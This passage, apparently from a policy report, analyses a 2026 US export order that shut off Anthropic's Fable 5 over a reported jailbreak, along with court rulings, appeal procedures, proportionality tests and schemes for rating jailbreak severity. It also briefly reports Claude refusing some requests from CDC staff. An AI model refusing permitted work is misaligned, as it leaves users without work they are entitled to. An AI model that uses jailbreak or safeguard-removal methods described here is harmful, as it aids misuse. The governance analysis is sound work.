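The difference between the statutes explains part of the courts' disagreement. An open dispute over contract terms might make a company a "person" who manipulates a product under one statute without making it "an adversary" who threatens sabotage under the other, so both courts could be right on that question. But the courts also disagreed about free speech and due process, and the same Constitution applies under both statutes.

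The two courts were reviewing somewhat different acts. Lin considered the posts by Trump and Hegseth, including the insults and the boycott, and read the formal designation as completing what those posts had begun. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like a customer's decision. This helps explain their different results on retaliation, but not fully, because Hegseth's reasons for the two designations came out of the same quarrel in the same week.

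The judges often described the same incidents, so the record made less difference than one might expect. In one, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Lin stressed that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals to government users as evidence that trained-in restrictions can interfere with government use. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin observed that the company did nothing to stop it, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Katsas emphasised the uncertainty the episode left.

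The two courts differed most on deference, the weight a judge gives to officials' judgement on matters the officials know better. Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon considerable deference, but she still required some concrete reason to expect sabotage. The majority in Washington asked whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, and found a few ambiguous incidents enough to make it so. Republican presidents appointed all three appellate judges, and one of them sided with Anthropic, so politics doesn't fully explain the difference.

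The due process ruling is harder to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same appeals court had decided five weeks earlier. The urgency exception could explain the difference, since there was an active military conflict in 2026 and section 4713 expressly allows officials to postpone notice. But the evidence of urgency is thin, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Removing it overnight might well have endangered an operation, which is a fair reason to withdraw it slowly but doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't first send Anthropic the four-page memorandum and give it a few days to reply.

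According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also treated any procedural failings as harmless, because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This is the most troubling part of the ruling, because it protects a company least when the official is most determined, and so rewards officials for announcing their conclusions before they have examined the evidence. Lin would excuse a procedural error only if it clearly had no bearing on the decision, and she held that Hegseth's commitment to his course did not rule out a change of mind. Her approach avoids that problem, though judges will sometimes send a decision back only for the official to make it again.

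### Applying the rulings to a model in public use

Neither supply-chain statute would let an agency order a company to withdraw a model from the public. The Pentagon's best argument is that a customer may refuse a supplier who rejects an essential term. That argument would not justify a withdrawal order, because the agency would be stopping the company from dealing with other people rather than acting as a customer, and judges usually ask for more justification for that.

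A developer would also have a stronger claim to a hearing than Anthropic had, because the developer would lose the right to sell a product to anyone, not only the chance to compete for federal contracts. Under *Hesai* and Lin's ruling, the agency would normally have to state its finding in writing, hand over the unclassified evidence and consider a written reply before the order took effect. By Anthropic's account, the June letter did not meet this standard.

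The government's case for urgency would often be stronger too. Military copies of Claude were on systems that the Pentagon controlled, whereas any attacker who learns of a flaw in a public model's safeguards can exploit it. A court applying *Hesai* would still want details, such as who could use the flaw, what damage they could do within days, and why the company could not block it in that time. If attacks were already under way, the agency could probably act first and hear the company afterwards. It would have trouble explaining why it could not wait for the company's response if it was only concerned that someone might eventually find a more dangerous version of the flaw.

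A planned release of a model's weights is the closest parallel to the terrorist group's bank account. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so even a one-day delay could defeat the order's purpose. With a hosted model, the developer can still cut off access after the hearing, although that does not undo attacks carried out before then.

The D.C. Circuit's approach would leave officials much freer. If Congress passed a law on dangerous models with an urgency clause like the one in section 4713, an agency could withdraw a model immediately, send its full reasons two weeks later, and then consider the company's objections itself. A two-week wait may lose a contractor some business, but for a public model it could be most of the time the order is in force, as the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days.

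An agency could also lose its main factual argument and still win. The Pentagon dropped its backdoor theory and won on the company's power over training. Suppose an agency withdraws a model because of one bypass, and the developer shows that the bypass reveals nothing dangerous. If the standard of review were deferential enough, the agency could answer that it is still worried about the model's general abilities. The developer would then have used its one chance to reply on a reason that no longer mattered. Requiring the agency to state every ground in writing at the outset would help, provided that the court held it to those grounds.

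Foreign developers are less certain to have due process rights. Lin observed that some foreign targets of a supply-chain designation have none, but under *Hesai* a Chinese company can sometimes claim them. Customers are worse off, because both rulings concern only what the government owes the company it names. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm after the February directives, but neither court had to decide whether any of them should have had their own warning or hearing.

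## Appeal rights: who hears the challenge, how fast, and what happens meanwhile

Formally, Anthropic could appeal the order of 12 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, the appeals chapter of the export regulations, lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a bureau action ask the Under Secretary who runs the bureau to reconsider. The exceptions do not include "is informed" letters. An appeal must arrive within 45 days, so the company had until 27 July, almost four weeks after the department withdrew the order.

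The right would probably have done Anthropic little good. An appeal right has several parts, and one missing part can make the rest worthless.

| Part | What the law has to settle | What happens if it is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Whether the developer, its customers or ordinary users may bring a challenge | The only party allowed to object may prefer to bargain |
| Decision-maker | Who hears the challenge, and whether they can change the order | Officials judge their own decision |
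| Deadline | How soon a ruling must come | The order ends before anyone rules on it |
| Standard and burden | How sure the decision-maker must be, and which side has to prove its case | Officials can win by showing only that they were worried |
| Evidence | What the challenger may see, including secret material | The challenger has to guess what to answer |
| Interim effect | Whether the order applies during the appeal | The winner has already suffered the harm |
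| Remedy | Whether the winner gets the order cancelled, narrowed or paid for | The ruling changes nothing |

An appeal can be useless even if the developer gets an independent judge, sees the whole file and has the benefit of any doubt. If the order stays in force and the judge takes nine months to decide, the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

### Asking BIS to reconsider

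The Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the June letter before Congress. Granting an appeal would have required him to overrule his superior, Lutnick, who had signed the letter. He may pass an appeal to another BIS official, but not to anyone outside the bureau.

The challenger must file a full written statement of why the action should be reversed, so the burden is on the company. In June, Anthropic would have had to answer reasons that it says it had heard only verbally. The Under Secretary chooses whether to hold a hearing, may rely on any document available to BIS, and may consult anyone. The regulation requires a decision within "a reasonable time" but sets no number of days. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

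The procedure has two strengths. Its wording on who may appeal is broad enough that some customers could try to appeal. The Under Secretary also has to give written reasons for the decision, so a developer that lost would at least get the explanation missing from the June letter.

A related BIS procedure, for temporary export bans, gives some idea of the pace, though from only one case. According to PRIA's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal*, the appellants filed on 11 February 2026. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within an agency, recommended dismissal on 14 May, and the Under Secretary agreed on 26 May. The appeal took 104 days, almost six times as long as the June shutdown. The ban had already lapsed, so the department called the appeal moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. It did not cancel the ban retrospectively, produce documents, pay costs or correct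 the public record.

Six days into that shutdown, the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had to ask who in the administration could restore access, by what criteria and on what timeline. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the department's concern and a chance to fix the problem.

### What the export statute leaves to the courts

A company that loses an appeal inside an agency can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge can cancel a decision that is unlawful or badly reasoned. But *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 statute, exempts most of the department's export functions from the Act's rules on public comment, formal hearings and judicial review. The National Academies noted that the export law of 1979 also had such an exemption and was the only major export statute that did.

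One of the two exceptions in section 4821 is for civil fines, which the department can impose only after a formal hearing. So a company could get more procedural protection by defying an order than by obeying it, though defiance would be reckless because the June letter also threatened criminal penalties. The D.C. Circuit accepted in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) that the department can also fine a company for helping to break the export rules without showing that the company knew it was doing so.

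FedEx had settled two sets of charges over its deliveries, for $370,000 and $500,000, and had given up its right to contest either settlement in court. About a year after the second settlement, it sued over the department's reading of the law. Because section 4821 ruled out an ordinary lawsuit, FedEx had to argue that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers.

That kind of claim survives because Congress excluded review under only one Act. But a challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is clear and mandatory. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not enough. The judges ruled against FedEx and called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

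Eleven days later the same court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and he also wrote this September's ruling against Anthropic. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In 2020 the department accused it of using forced labour, which it denies, and added it to the Entity List of foreign parties that generally cannot receive American exports. The company argued that the relevant part of the statute covers threats such as weapons programmes and terrorism but does not mention human rights.

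Katsas relied on a catch-all clause that lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute. He added that judges owe officials extra deference on foreign policy and security. The ruling came almost exactly two years after the listing and decided only whether Changji could have temporary relief while its case continued.

These decisions weaken several of the arguments against the June order. The order fitted badly with section 744.22, the department's own regulation on military intelligence, but Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could ever be *ultra vires*. A judge might also treat the dispute over whether using a hosted model is an export as an ordinary disagreement about what "export" means.

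February's tariff ruling may also help less than it first appears, because IEEPA has no equivalent of section 4821. The major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress, whereas an *ultra vires* claim requires a clear prohibition.

The most promising argument under the statute is probably the one the members of Congress raised about interagency review and public notice. If the statute requires those steps for an "is informed" letter, skipping them would violate a specific command. Kessler disputes that it requires the review.

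Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims. The trial court in the FedEx case heard one and rejected it, but FedEx objected to the rule itself, not to the lack of a hearing. *Contrary to National Security*, a Columbia law journal article, finds that companies have generally struggled to challenge Entity List decisions with due process and *ultra vires* claims. An American developer that received no notice would have a stronger case after *Hesai*, though Hesai itself won only a fairer procedure.

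Some scholars expect judges to become less deferential. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, sees a particular risk for agencies such as BIS that rely on broad terms like "national security". Donohue (2026) finds that courts have narrowed the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for foreign affairs, and expects the Act to play a larger role in security matters. But the 2024 ruling interpreted the Act's review provisions, and Congress has exempted export control from them. Unless Congress amends section 4821, the ruling may have little effect on orders like the June one.

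### How aviation reviews an emergency order

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificate a pilot or airline needs to fly. Under the aviation provisions of the U.S. Code, it must first state its reasons and, except in an emergency, hear the holder's answer. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and the appeal normally puts the order on hold. Under the U.S. Code (2009), the NTSB is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact and may replace a suspension with a fine.

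In an emergency, the FAA's order takes effect immediately. Until 2000, the NTSB could not review the FAA's claim that there was an emergency. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* recounts that pilots' unions, airlines and other groups backed a law to provide due process "where now none exists". Congress agreed, and review now has two stages.

In the first, the holder challenges only the FAA's claim that there is an emergency. The FAA has two days to reply, and an NTSB judge decides from the written filings. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether safety would probably suffer if the order were suspended during the appeal. Both sides may also submit evidence on whether the emergency is real.

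No one can appeal the judge's ruling on the emergency. The NTSB explained in 2003 that several layers of review would hardly fit into the five days Congress allows. The second stage is a full hearing on the order itself, with witnesses and cross-examination.

The time limits come from these rules and the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Here they are applied to the June letter, using the latest date allowed at each step. Under the rules, the count of days for the emergency petition excludes weekends and public holidays, including 19 June.

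| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | | Friday 12 June |
| The company disputes the emergency | 2 days after the order | Tuesday 16 June |
| The company appeals the order itself | 10 days after the order | Monday 22 June |
| A judge rules on the emergency | 5 days after the petition | Wednesday 24 June |
| A judge holds the full hearing | 30 days after the appeal | Wednesday 22 July |

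The full hearing could have come three weeks after the department withdrew the controls. Only the first stage was fast enough to matter, and if Anthropic had won it, Fable 5 could have returned about a week earlier. A version for AI could also count weekends, since both hackers and customers work on them, and the ruling would then have come by 19 June.

Anthropic might not have won, because a cautious judge who was told to assume that Amazon's bypass worked as officials alleged could easily have kept the models off for another month. But the company could have submitted its evidence that weaker models produced the same results. The government would have had to put its allegations in a formal complaint by 29 June, knowing from the start that someone outside the department would read them.

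The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation judges apply a large body of published rules to familiar kinds of conduct, such as a pilot flying drunk or an airline neglecting repairs. Nobody has published equivalent standards for jailbreaks, so a judge ruling quickly on one would mostly be guessing.

### Food recalls, foreign investment and sanctions

Food law is even faster. Under the recall provision in the U.S. Code, the government must find a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or mislabelled and will cause serious harm or death, then give the company a chance to recall it voluntarily. If the company refuses, officials can order it to stop distribution at once, but they must offer an informal hearing within two days. For the June order, the deadline for that hearing would have been Sunday 14 June.

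If the grounds are inadequate, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must cancel or change the order. Only the head of the FDA can order or cancel a recall, which keeps junior staff from using the power casually. But the FDA reviews its own order, which is a weakness. A similar provision in the U.S. Code for controlled drugs allows ten days for the hearing.

Foreign-investment review mostly takes place before a purchase is completed. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, a committee of agencies has 45 days to review a foreign purchase of an American business and another 45 to investigate it, with a possible 15-day extension. The president then has 15 days to decide. During this process, the companies can answer questions and offer safeguards. Courts cannot review the president's decision, though *Ralls* established that they can require a fair procedure. This timetable suits a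 purchase that can wait, but for Fable 5 it would have left the outcome undecided until 25 September, even without the extension.

Sanctions challenges are the slowest. A person or company on the Treasury's sanctions list can ask the office that listed it to reconsider, submit evidence, and propose changes such as removing a director. The office must give a written decision, but its rules set no deadline and do not require it to hold a meeting. The listing stays in force during the review. Unlike the target of an export order, someone who loses can bring an ordinary lawsuit under the Administrative Procedure Act.

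| Procedure | Who hears the first challenge | Time limit | Does the order apply meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order | The head of BIS | "A reasonable time" | Yes, unless the head of BIS suspends it |
| Aviation emergency | A judge at a separate agency | 5 days on the emergency, 30 for the full hearing | Yes, unless the judge suspends it |
| Food recall | The FDA | 2 days for a hearing | Yes |
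| Foreign investment | The reviewing committee, before the president decides | 105 days in all, or 120 with an extension | There is usually no final order yet |
| Sanctions | The office that made the listing | None | Yes |

The Atlantic Council proposes borrowing requirements for written findings and reports to Congress from sanctions and investment law. Congressional committees would receive a finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. Congress would have received the government's evidence by 14 June under the 48-hour rule. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this shutdown, which ended 12 days before the limit. Aviation is the better model for challenging the order itself, because it combines a short deadline with a judge from outside the agency.

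### A hearing before the order or after it

Officials can object that an attacker will not wait for a hearing. Whether this objection outweighs the benefit depends on how often officials are wrong and how much damage a dangerous model can do in the meantime. The following hypothetical example uses invented numbers to show the trade-off.

Suppose that half of all orders are justified and half are mistaken. A hearing catches half of the mistakes and never cancels a justified order. Each order lasts 18 days. A mistaken shutdown does 1 unit of harm a day, and leaving a dangerous model running does H units of harm a day.

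A one-day hearing before the order prevents a mistaken 18-day shutdown in a quarter of cases, since half the orders are mistaken and the hearing catches half of those. But in the half of cases where the model really is dangerous, it stays on for one more day. The average gain over having no hearing is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × H = 4.5 − 0.5H

Alternatively, the order takes effect at once and a review ends any mistake it catches on day 5. This saves the remaining 13 days and never leaves a dangerous model on:

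0.5 × 0.5 × 13 = 3.25

A hearing beforehand is better than a quick review afterwards only if 4.5 − 0.5H is more than 3.25, which means H must be below 2.5. If a dangerous model does more than 2.5 times as much daily damage as a needless shutdown, officials should act first and hold the review quickly afterwards. If H is above 9, a hearing beforehand would be worse than no hearing at all.

A model that helps intruders break into hospital networks could well exceed 2.5, while one whose suspected fault is minor, or that few people know how to misuse, could fall below it. The difficulty is that the two sides disagree about H, as Anthropic and the government did in June.

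The example leaves out the chance that reviewers wrongly release a dangerous model. If they do this for 5 percent of justified orders, the gains fall to 4.5 − 0.95H for the earlier hearing and 3.25 − 0.325H for the later review, and the earlier hearing is better only if H is below 2. The example also assumes that harm is the same every day, though one bad day might be catastrophic, and that a rushed hearing is as accurate as a review with five days to gather evidence. It leaves out customers who never come back after a mistaken shutdown, and the possibility that officials who expect a review make fewer mistakes.

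A hearing also doesn't have to take a whole day. If a neutral person had heard both sides for three of the hours that officials say they spent pleading with Anthropic on 12 June, the delay would have done an eighth as much harm, and the earlier hearing would be better for any H below 20. But this depends on how accurate the short hearing is. If it caught only a quarter of mistakes, it could gain at most 2.25, and the review on day 5 would be better whatever the value of H.

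A company could get both a hearing before an order and a quick review after it. The agency could hear the company by video for a few hours, issue the order if it is still worried, and defend it before an outside judge within the week. In the meantime, the developer might block only the suspect type of request, which would reduce the harm from waiting.

### Secret evidence and technical judgement

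A fast hearing is of little use to a company that cannot see the evidence. Part 756 allows the government to show classified material to a court privately, without the challenger present, so the judge hears only the government's explanation of it.

When the government relies on secret evidence, the usual remedy is to let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. In Britain, a "special advocate" can see the evidence and argue for the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss it with that party. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western United States held that the Treasury, which had sanctioned an Islamic charity, should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or letting a cleared lawyer see it. The court also found that the error had not affected the result.

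In a dispute about AI, cleared lawyers may miss the decisive objection if they cannot ask the company's engineers whether a supposed attack would work, so at least one engineer would need a clearance too. The vetting has to happen before any dispute, since the Pentagon took 18 months to clear Anthropic and the June order lasted 18 days. The government can reasonably reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, so it would make sense to clear only two or three people at each frontier developer.

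Judges can also question whether something needs to be secret. In October 2025 Judge John Bates rejected BIS's attempt to withhold records on its listing of a Chinese chipmaker (WorldECR, *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents*, 2025). He wanted BIS to give more than a "mere recitation of damage" from releasing classified information. That case concerned public access to records, but a judge reviewing an order against a model could ask for the same kind of explanation.

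Critics of court review also doubt that judges understand the technology well enough. Few judges could tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one without help, but they often do not need to test this themselves. They need to know whether officials tested it, whether the result supports the order, and whether anyone answered the company's objections. Judge Lin, for example, could follow the sworn evidence about how the Pentagon installs Claude.

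For harder questions, a court could appoint its own expert. The US court that approves secret surveillance can already call on cleared outside advisers, some of whom specialize in communications technology. A standing panel for AI might pair a judge with two technical members who could order a test and read the results. In June, such a panel could have asked CAISI to repeat Amazon's demonstration on several competing models, which might have taken a few days.

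Neutral members would be hard to find, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for a developer or own shares in one. Government laboratories and universities are the most likely sources, though a government scientist may hesitate to contradict a cabinet secretary.

Deference is a separate problem that better expertise would not remove. Courts have good reasons to give officials' forecasts some weight, because officials may know from intelligence what a hostile government intends, and because voters can hold their superiors, but not judges, responsible for an attack. However, if a court gave every claim in an order against a public model as much weight as the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's worries about Claude, a hearing could rarely change the result.

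A reviewer could sensibly defer to the government's judgement about what an adversary might do, such as whether Chinese military intelligence would want Fable 5, but not on facts that anyone can test. For example, anyone could run the much weaker Haiku 4.5 to see whether it can reproduce the same exploit.

### Customers who want to challenge an order

Developers may prefer to bargain, since they need the government's goodwill for their next release. Customers risk less by challenging the Commerce Department, and some could lose more from the shutdown than developers would.

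To have standing to sue in federal court, a customer must show that it suffered a real harm, that the order caused the harm, and that a ruling would probably cure it. Legion LegalTech could point to its claimed contractual right to use Fable 5. It could also point to its product, which it told the court had lost a central tool "instantaneously", in a passage quoted by Business Standard.

Causation would be the harder point for many others. The government could argue that an American customer's complaint was really against Anthropic, which chose to switch the models off for Americans too. The customer's answer is that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order. Legion was better placed than most because the letter directly covered its Canadian developers.

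Standing lets a customer bring a challenge, but the customer usually does not know what evidence the government has and cannot prove that the model is safe. It can describe the damage from the shutdown, which officials and the developer may not know in detail. A hospital, for example, could explain that its staff used the model to check prescriptions and that the replacement makes more errors.

The aviation rules handle outside participation well. Anyone with a financial or other legitimate interest that the existing parties do not adequately represent can ask to join a case, provided that their joining would not delay the case or broaden it too much. The judge decides how much the newcomer may participate. By contrast, the food statute gives only the responsible company a right to the hearing.

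Ordinary users would still be unrepresented. Someone who pays a small subscription loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but millions of such losses add up. A consumer organisation could speak for these users, or the reviewing body could appoint a representative. Either would have to work within days, which would be impossible if every affected business were admitted separately. One representative for each main group of users would be enough in most cases.

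### What a successful challenger gets

If the model is still off, a challenger that wins mainly needs the order cancelled or narrowed. The quickest relief in court is a preliminary injunction, which suspends an order while the case continues. The challenger must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm a later ruling could not repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour suspension. Legion's claim of irreparable harm was plausible for a software company, but Legion would have struggled to show that it was likely to win under the *Changji* test.

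Once officials withdraw an order, courts usually drop the case. An agency can therefore avoid a ruling by withdrawing its order shortly before one is due, then use the same power again. Courts do sometimes continue if the same dispute is likely to recur between the same parties and would always end before a court could rule. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Anthropic make that argument had it sued. A statute could require the reviewing body to finish any case it has begun, even if officials withdraw the order.

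Money is harder to get. Courts cannot award damages in lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but courts seldom treat a temporary restriction on a product as a taking. The aviation rules let people who defeat the FAA claim legal costs, but under an Act that excludes large companies.

Full compensation for every mistaken shutdown would make officials consider the cost of a shutdown, which they do not bear now. It could also make them hesitate when a danger is real but uncertain, and taxpayers would be paying some of the world's richest companies. A narrower rule would compensate a developer or customer only if officials had no reasonable basis for the order when they made it. That rule would still require someone to judge the evidence after the model was back on, which nobody outside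 the government has been able to do for the June order.

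## Narrow targeting: matching the order to the danger

A judge who thinks an order went too far has to compare it with a milder one that would have worked. An order against a model can be broad or narrow in which developers it names, which model or version it covers, which capability it restricts, which users it affects, and how long it lasts.

| Dimension | A broad order | A narrower order | What the narrower order depends on |
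|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Every company with a frontier model | The company whose model has the fault | Evidence that other models do not share the fault |
| Model or version | All of a company's models | One version, with customers moved back to the previous one | An earlier version that still works and is safer |
| Capability | Everything the model does | Requests to find or exploit software flaws | A filter that recognises those requests |
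| Users | Everyone | Users whose identity the company has not checked | A way to check identity |
| Period | Until further notice | 14 days | Someone able to decide what happens on day 15 |

Companies and governments have already used most of the narrower forms. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after a fault came to light, and how Chinese regulators restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security worries. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists returning to an earlier version among its possible responses to misuse, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Fable 5 itself came with a limit on capability, since its guardrails passed sensitive questions,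 such as those about cybersecurity or biological warfare, to older and weaker models, according to the news site CyberScoop.

The June order named one developer and two models, but it covered every capability and every foreign user and had no end date. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, and that BIS did not tie this order to one.

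The dimensions can also offset each other. Shutting out every user for three days may do less harm than shutting out a small group for a year, so counting the dimensions on which each order is narrow won't show which order is milder. Judging that requires comparing what each order prevents with the harm it causes.

### The proportionality test

German courts developed a test for this comparison to control police powers, and courts across Europe now use it. It has three steps, and a measure that fails any of them is unlawful:

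1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well.
3. It must be balanced, meaning that the harm it does is not out of proportion to the benefit.

US law has no general test of this kind, but some of its rules are similar. When the government restricts speech because of its content, courts require the restriction to be narrowly tailored, meaning that it must serve a compelling interest and be the least restrictive way of doing so. Courts accept a looser fit for rules about the time, place or manner of speech, as long as the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The supply-chain statutes in the Pentagon case require a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", which covers only the second step. An official could truthfully make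 that finding about a shutdown that cuts off access for millions of people to prevent one small fraud.

The second step is hard to apply because a milder measure rarely works exactly as well. For example, suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and a filter catches 99 percent of the attacks but wrongly blocks 2 percent of the harmless requests. The 99 percent is close to what Anthropic reports for the classifier it trained in June, and the other numbers are invented.

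| Measure | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 99 | 19,998 |
| Shutdown | 100 | 999,900 |

Even the filter blocks about 200 harmless requests for every attack it stops. The shutdown also stops the one attack the filter lets through, so on a strict reading it is necessary, but it blocks another 979,902 harmless requests. The third step is to decide whether stopping that attack justifies blocking those requests, which depends on what the attacker could do. The shutdown is plainly excessive if the attack would deface a website, but it might be justified if the attack could cut off a region's electricity for a week.

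### Rasser's ladder of remedies

Rasser proposes a ladder of responses so that officials do not have to choose between approving a model and withdrawing it.

| What the evidence shows | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch, and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what people can misuse the model to do | Conditional deployment, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, a required repair |
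| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies |

Choosing a rung requires judging how serious the fault is. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it still works in long conversations and in tasks the model carries out by itself, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. On 30 June, Anthropic outlined a similar scheme, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of Anthropic's criteria is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.

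Neither outline specified how to combine the scores, and the method could change the result. For example, a jailbreak might work on every kind of request, survive long tasks and be posted online, but unlock nothing that a search engine would not find. If each criterion runs from 0 to 3, this jailbreak scores 3, 3, 3 and 0. Adding the scores gives 9 out of 12, which looks serious, while multiplying them gives 0, which is closer to the actual danger. Letting developers write the scale that determines when governments may restrict their products also creates a conflict of interest.

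If the government's account is right, what happened in June belongs on the third rung. Officials told FOX Business that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, which would mean that safeguards on a high-risk capability had failed. Anthropic's own model card for Fable 5 partly supports this account. CNAS reports from the card that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, self-directed tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

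According to Nolan, Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear on what evidence. This suspicion would move the case to the top rung.

The order matched neither the third rung nor the fourth. The third would have meant controlled access, which the department arranged for Mythos 5 only after two weeks. The fourth allows an emergency order but pairs it with classified review and escalation to other agencies. S&P Global reported that the head of BIS told Congress there had been no interagency review.

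According to Anthropic, the bypass reached only tasks that the classifiers blocked as a precaution, which puts it on the lowest rung. The company would have patched the fault and watched for misuse while Fable 5 stayed on sale. It already kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy that Anthropic says hurt it with customers.

The two sides were closer on the remedy than their statements suggest. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic produced a patch. They disagreed mainly about whether the public could keep using the model in the meantime. The answer depended on how much of Mythos's hacking ability the jailbreak unlocked.

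No independent body established this. White House officials asked the NSA to help review the flaw before they acted, and *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency thought Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. But that doesn't show how much damage someone could do afterwards, and the NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before the launch. CAISI tested the safeguards later, but it belongs to the department that issued the order, and the public knows its opinion only through Anthropic.

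A neutral tester could have measured the severity of the bypass directly. Suppose the tester sets 100 hacking tasks of increasing danger, and a weaker public model solves 20 while Mythos 5, with few safeguards, solves 80. The useful measure is how much of that gap Fable 5 closes with the bypass. If it solves 23 tasks, the result is (23 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 5 percent, and a patch should be enough. If it solves 74, the result is 90 percent, and the government's account is essentially right.

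The tester should also reword the technique, since an attacker would. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce variants of each reported jailbreak and try them on models across the industry. The tester would need to look at which of the 23 tasks the model solved as well as how many, because a single very dangerous task could go unnoticed in an average.

### Naming one company

An order against one company is narrow, but officials can use it to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. By the Cato Institute's principle of treating like cases alike, the administration should have been preparing letters to other developers, since they also sell models with advanced hacking abilities.

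Singling out one company may also achieve little. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model, withdrawing Fable 5 mostly hurts people who were using it properly.

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April within six hours of testing, according to CNAS, yet only Anthropic received a letter. An official justified this to Axios by saying that no other model had passed the level Mythos set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. Distinguishing models by capability is reasonable because a jailbreak can release only the abilities a model has, so a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model may be more dangerous than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one.

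It also partly answers Anthropic's warning that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt all new frontier releases if applied across the industry. A rule limited to Mythos-level models would stop far fewer releases. But the distinction helps the government only if Amazon's technique actually unlocked Mythos-level abilities, because otherwise Fable 5 gave attackers no more than its competitors did.

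The treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits the official's rule, since OpenAI held back a more capable model at the government's request. But the government treated OpenAI much more gently, imposing no licence requirement and no ban on its foreign staff. Hostility to Anthropic could explain the difference, but it could also be that OpenAI cooperated before its launch while Anthropic's model was already on sale, and two cases are too few to tell.

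The government can treat developers equally and still keep its order narrow by running the same test on every comparable model and restricting only those that fail. If the department had sent the June letter to every developer, it would also have satisfied Cato's principle, but it would have cut off far more people.

Officials would have good evidence for singling out a company if they could show that its model gives attackers abilities that competing models do not. If several models have the ability, officials could show that the other models' safeguards withstood the technique that defeated the company's. Records of real attacks carried out through one company's service would also justify acting against that service first. A company's refusal to make a repair that its competitors had made is weaker evidence, because the company and officials may disagree about what officials asked for,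 as they did in June.

Officials should also check why the report concerned this company. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5, and perhaps nobody tested the alternatives as thoroughly. A system that acts on whatever reports it receives will tend to punish the developers whose models outsiders test most, and a developer could reduce its risk by letting fewer outsiders test its models.

### Published and stolen weights

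Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An agency could slow down casual users by asking download sites to delete the files and telling cloud companies not to run the model. But a small change to the weights alters the file's digital fingerprint, so a cloud company would have trouble recognising a modified copy without inspecting all its customers' files.

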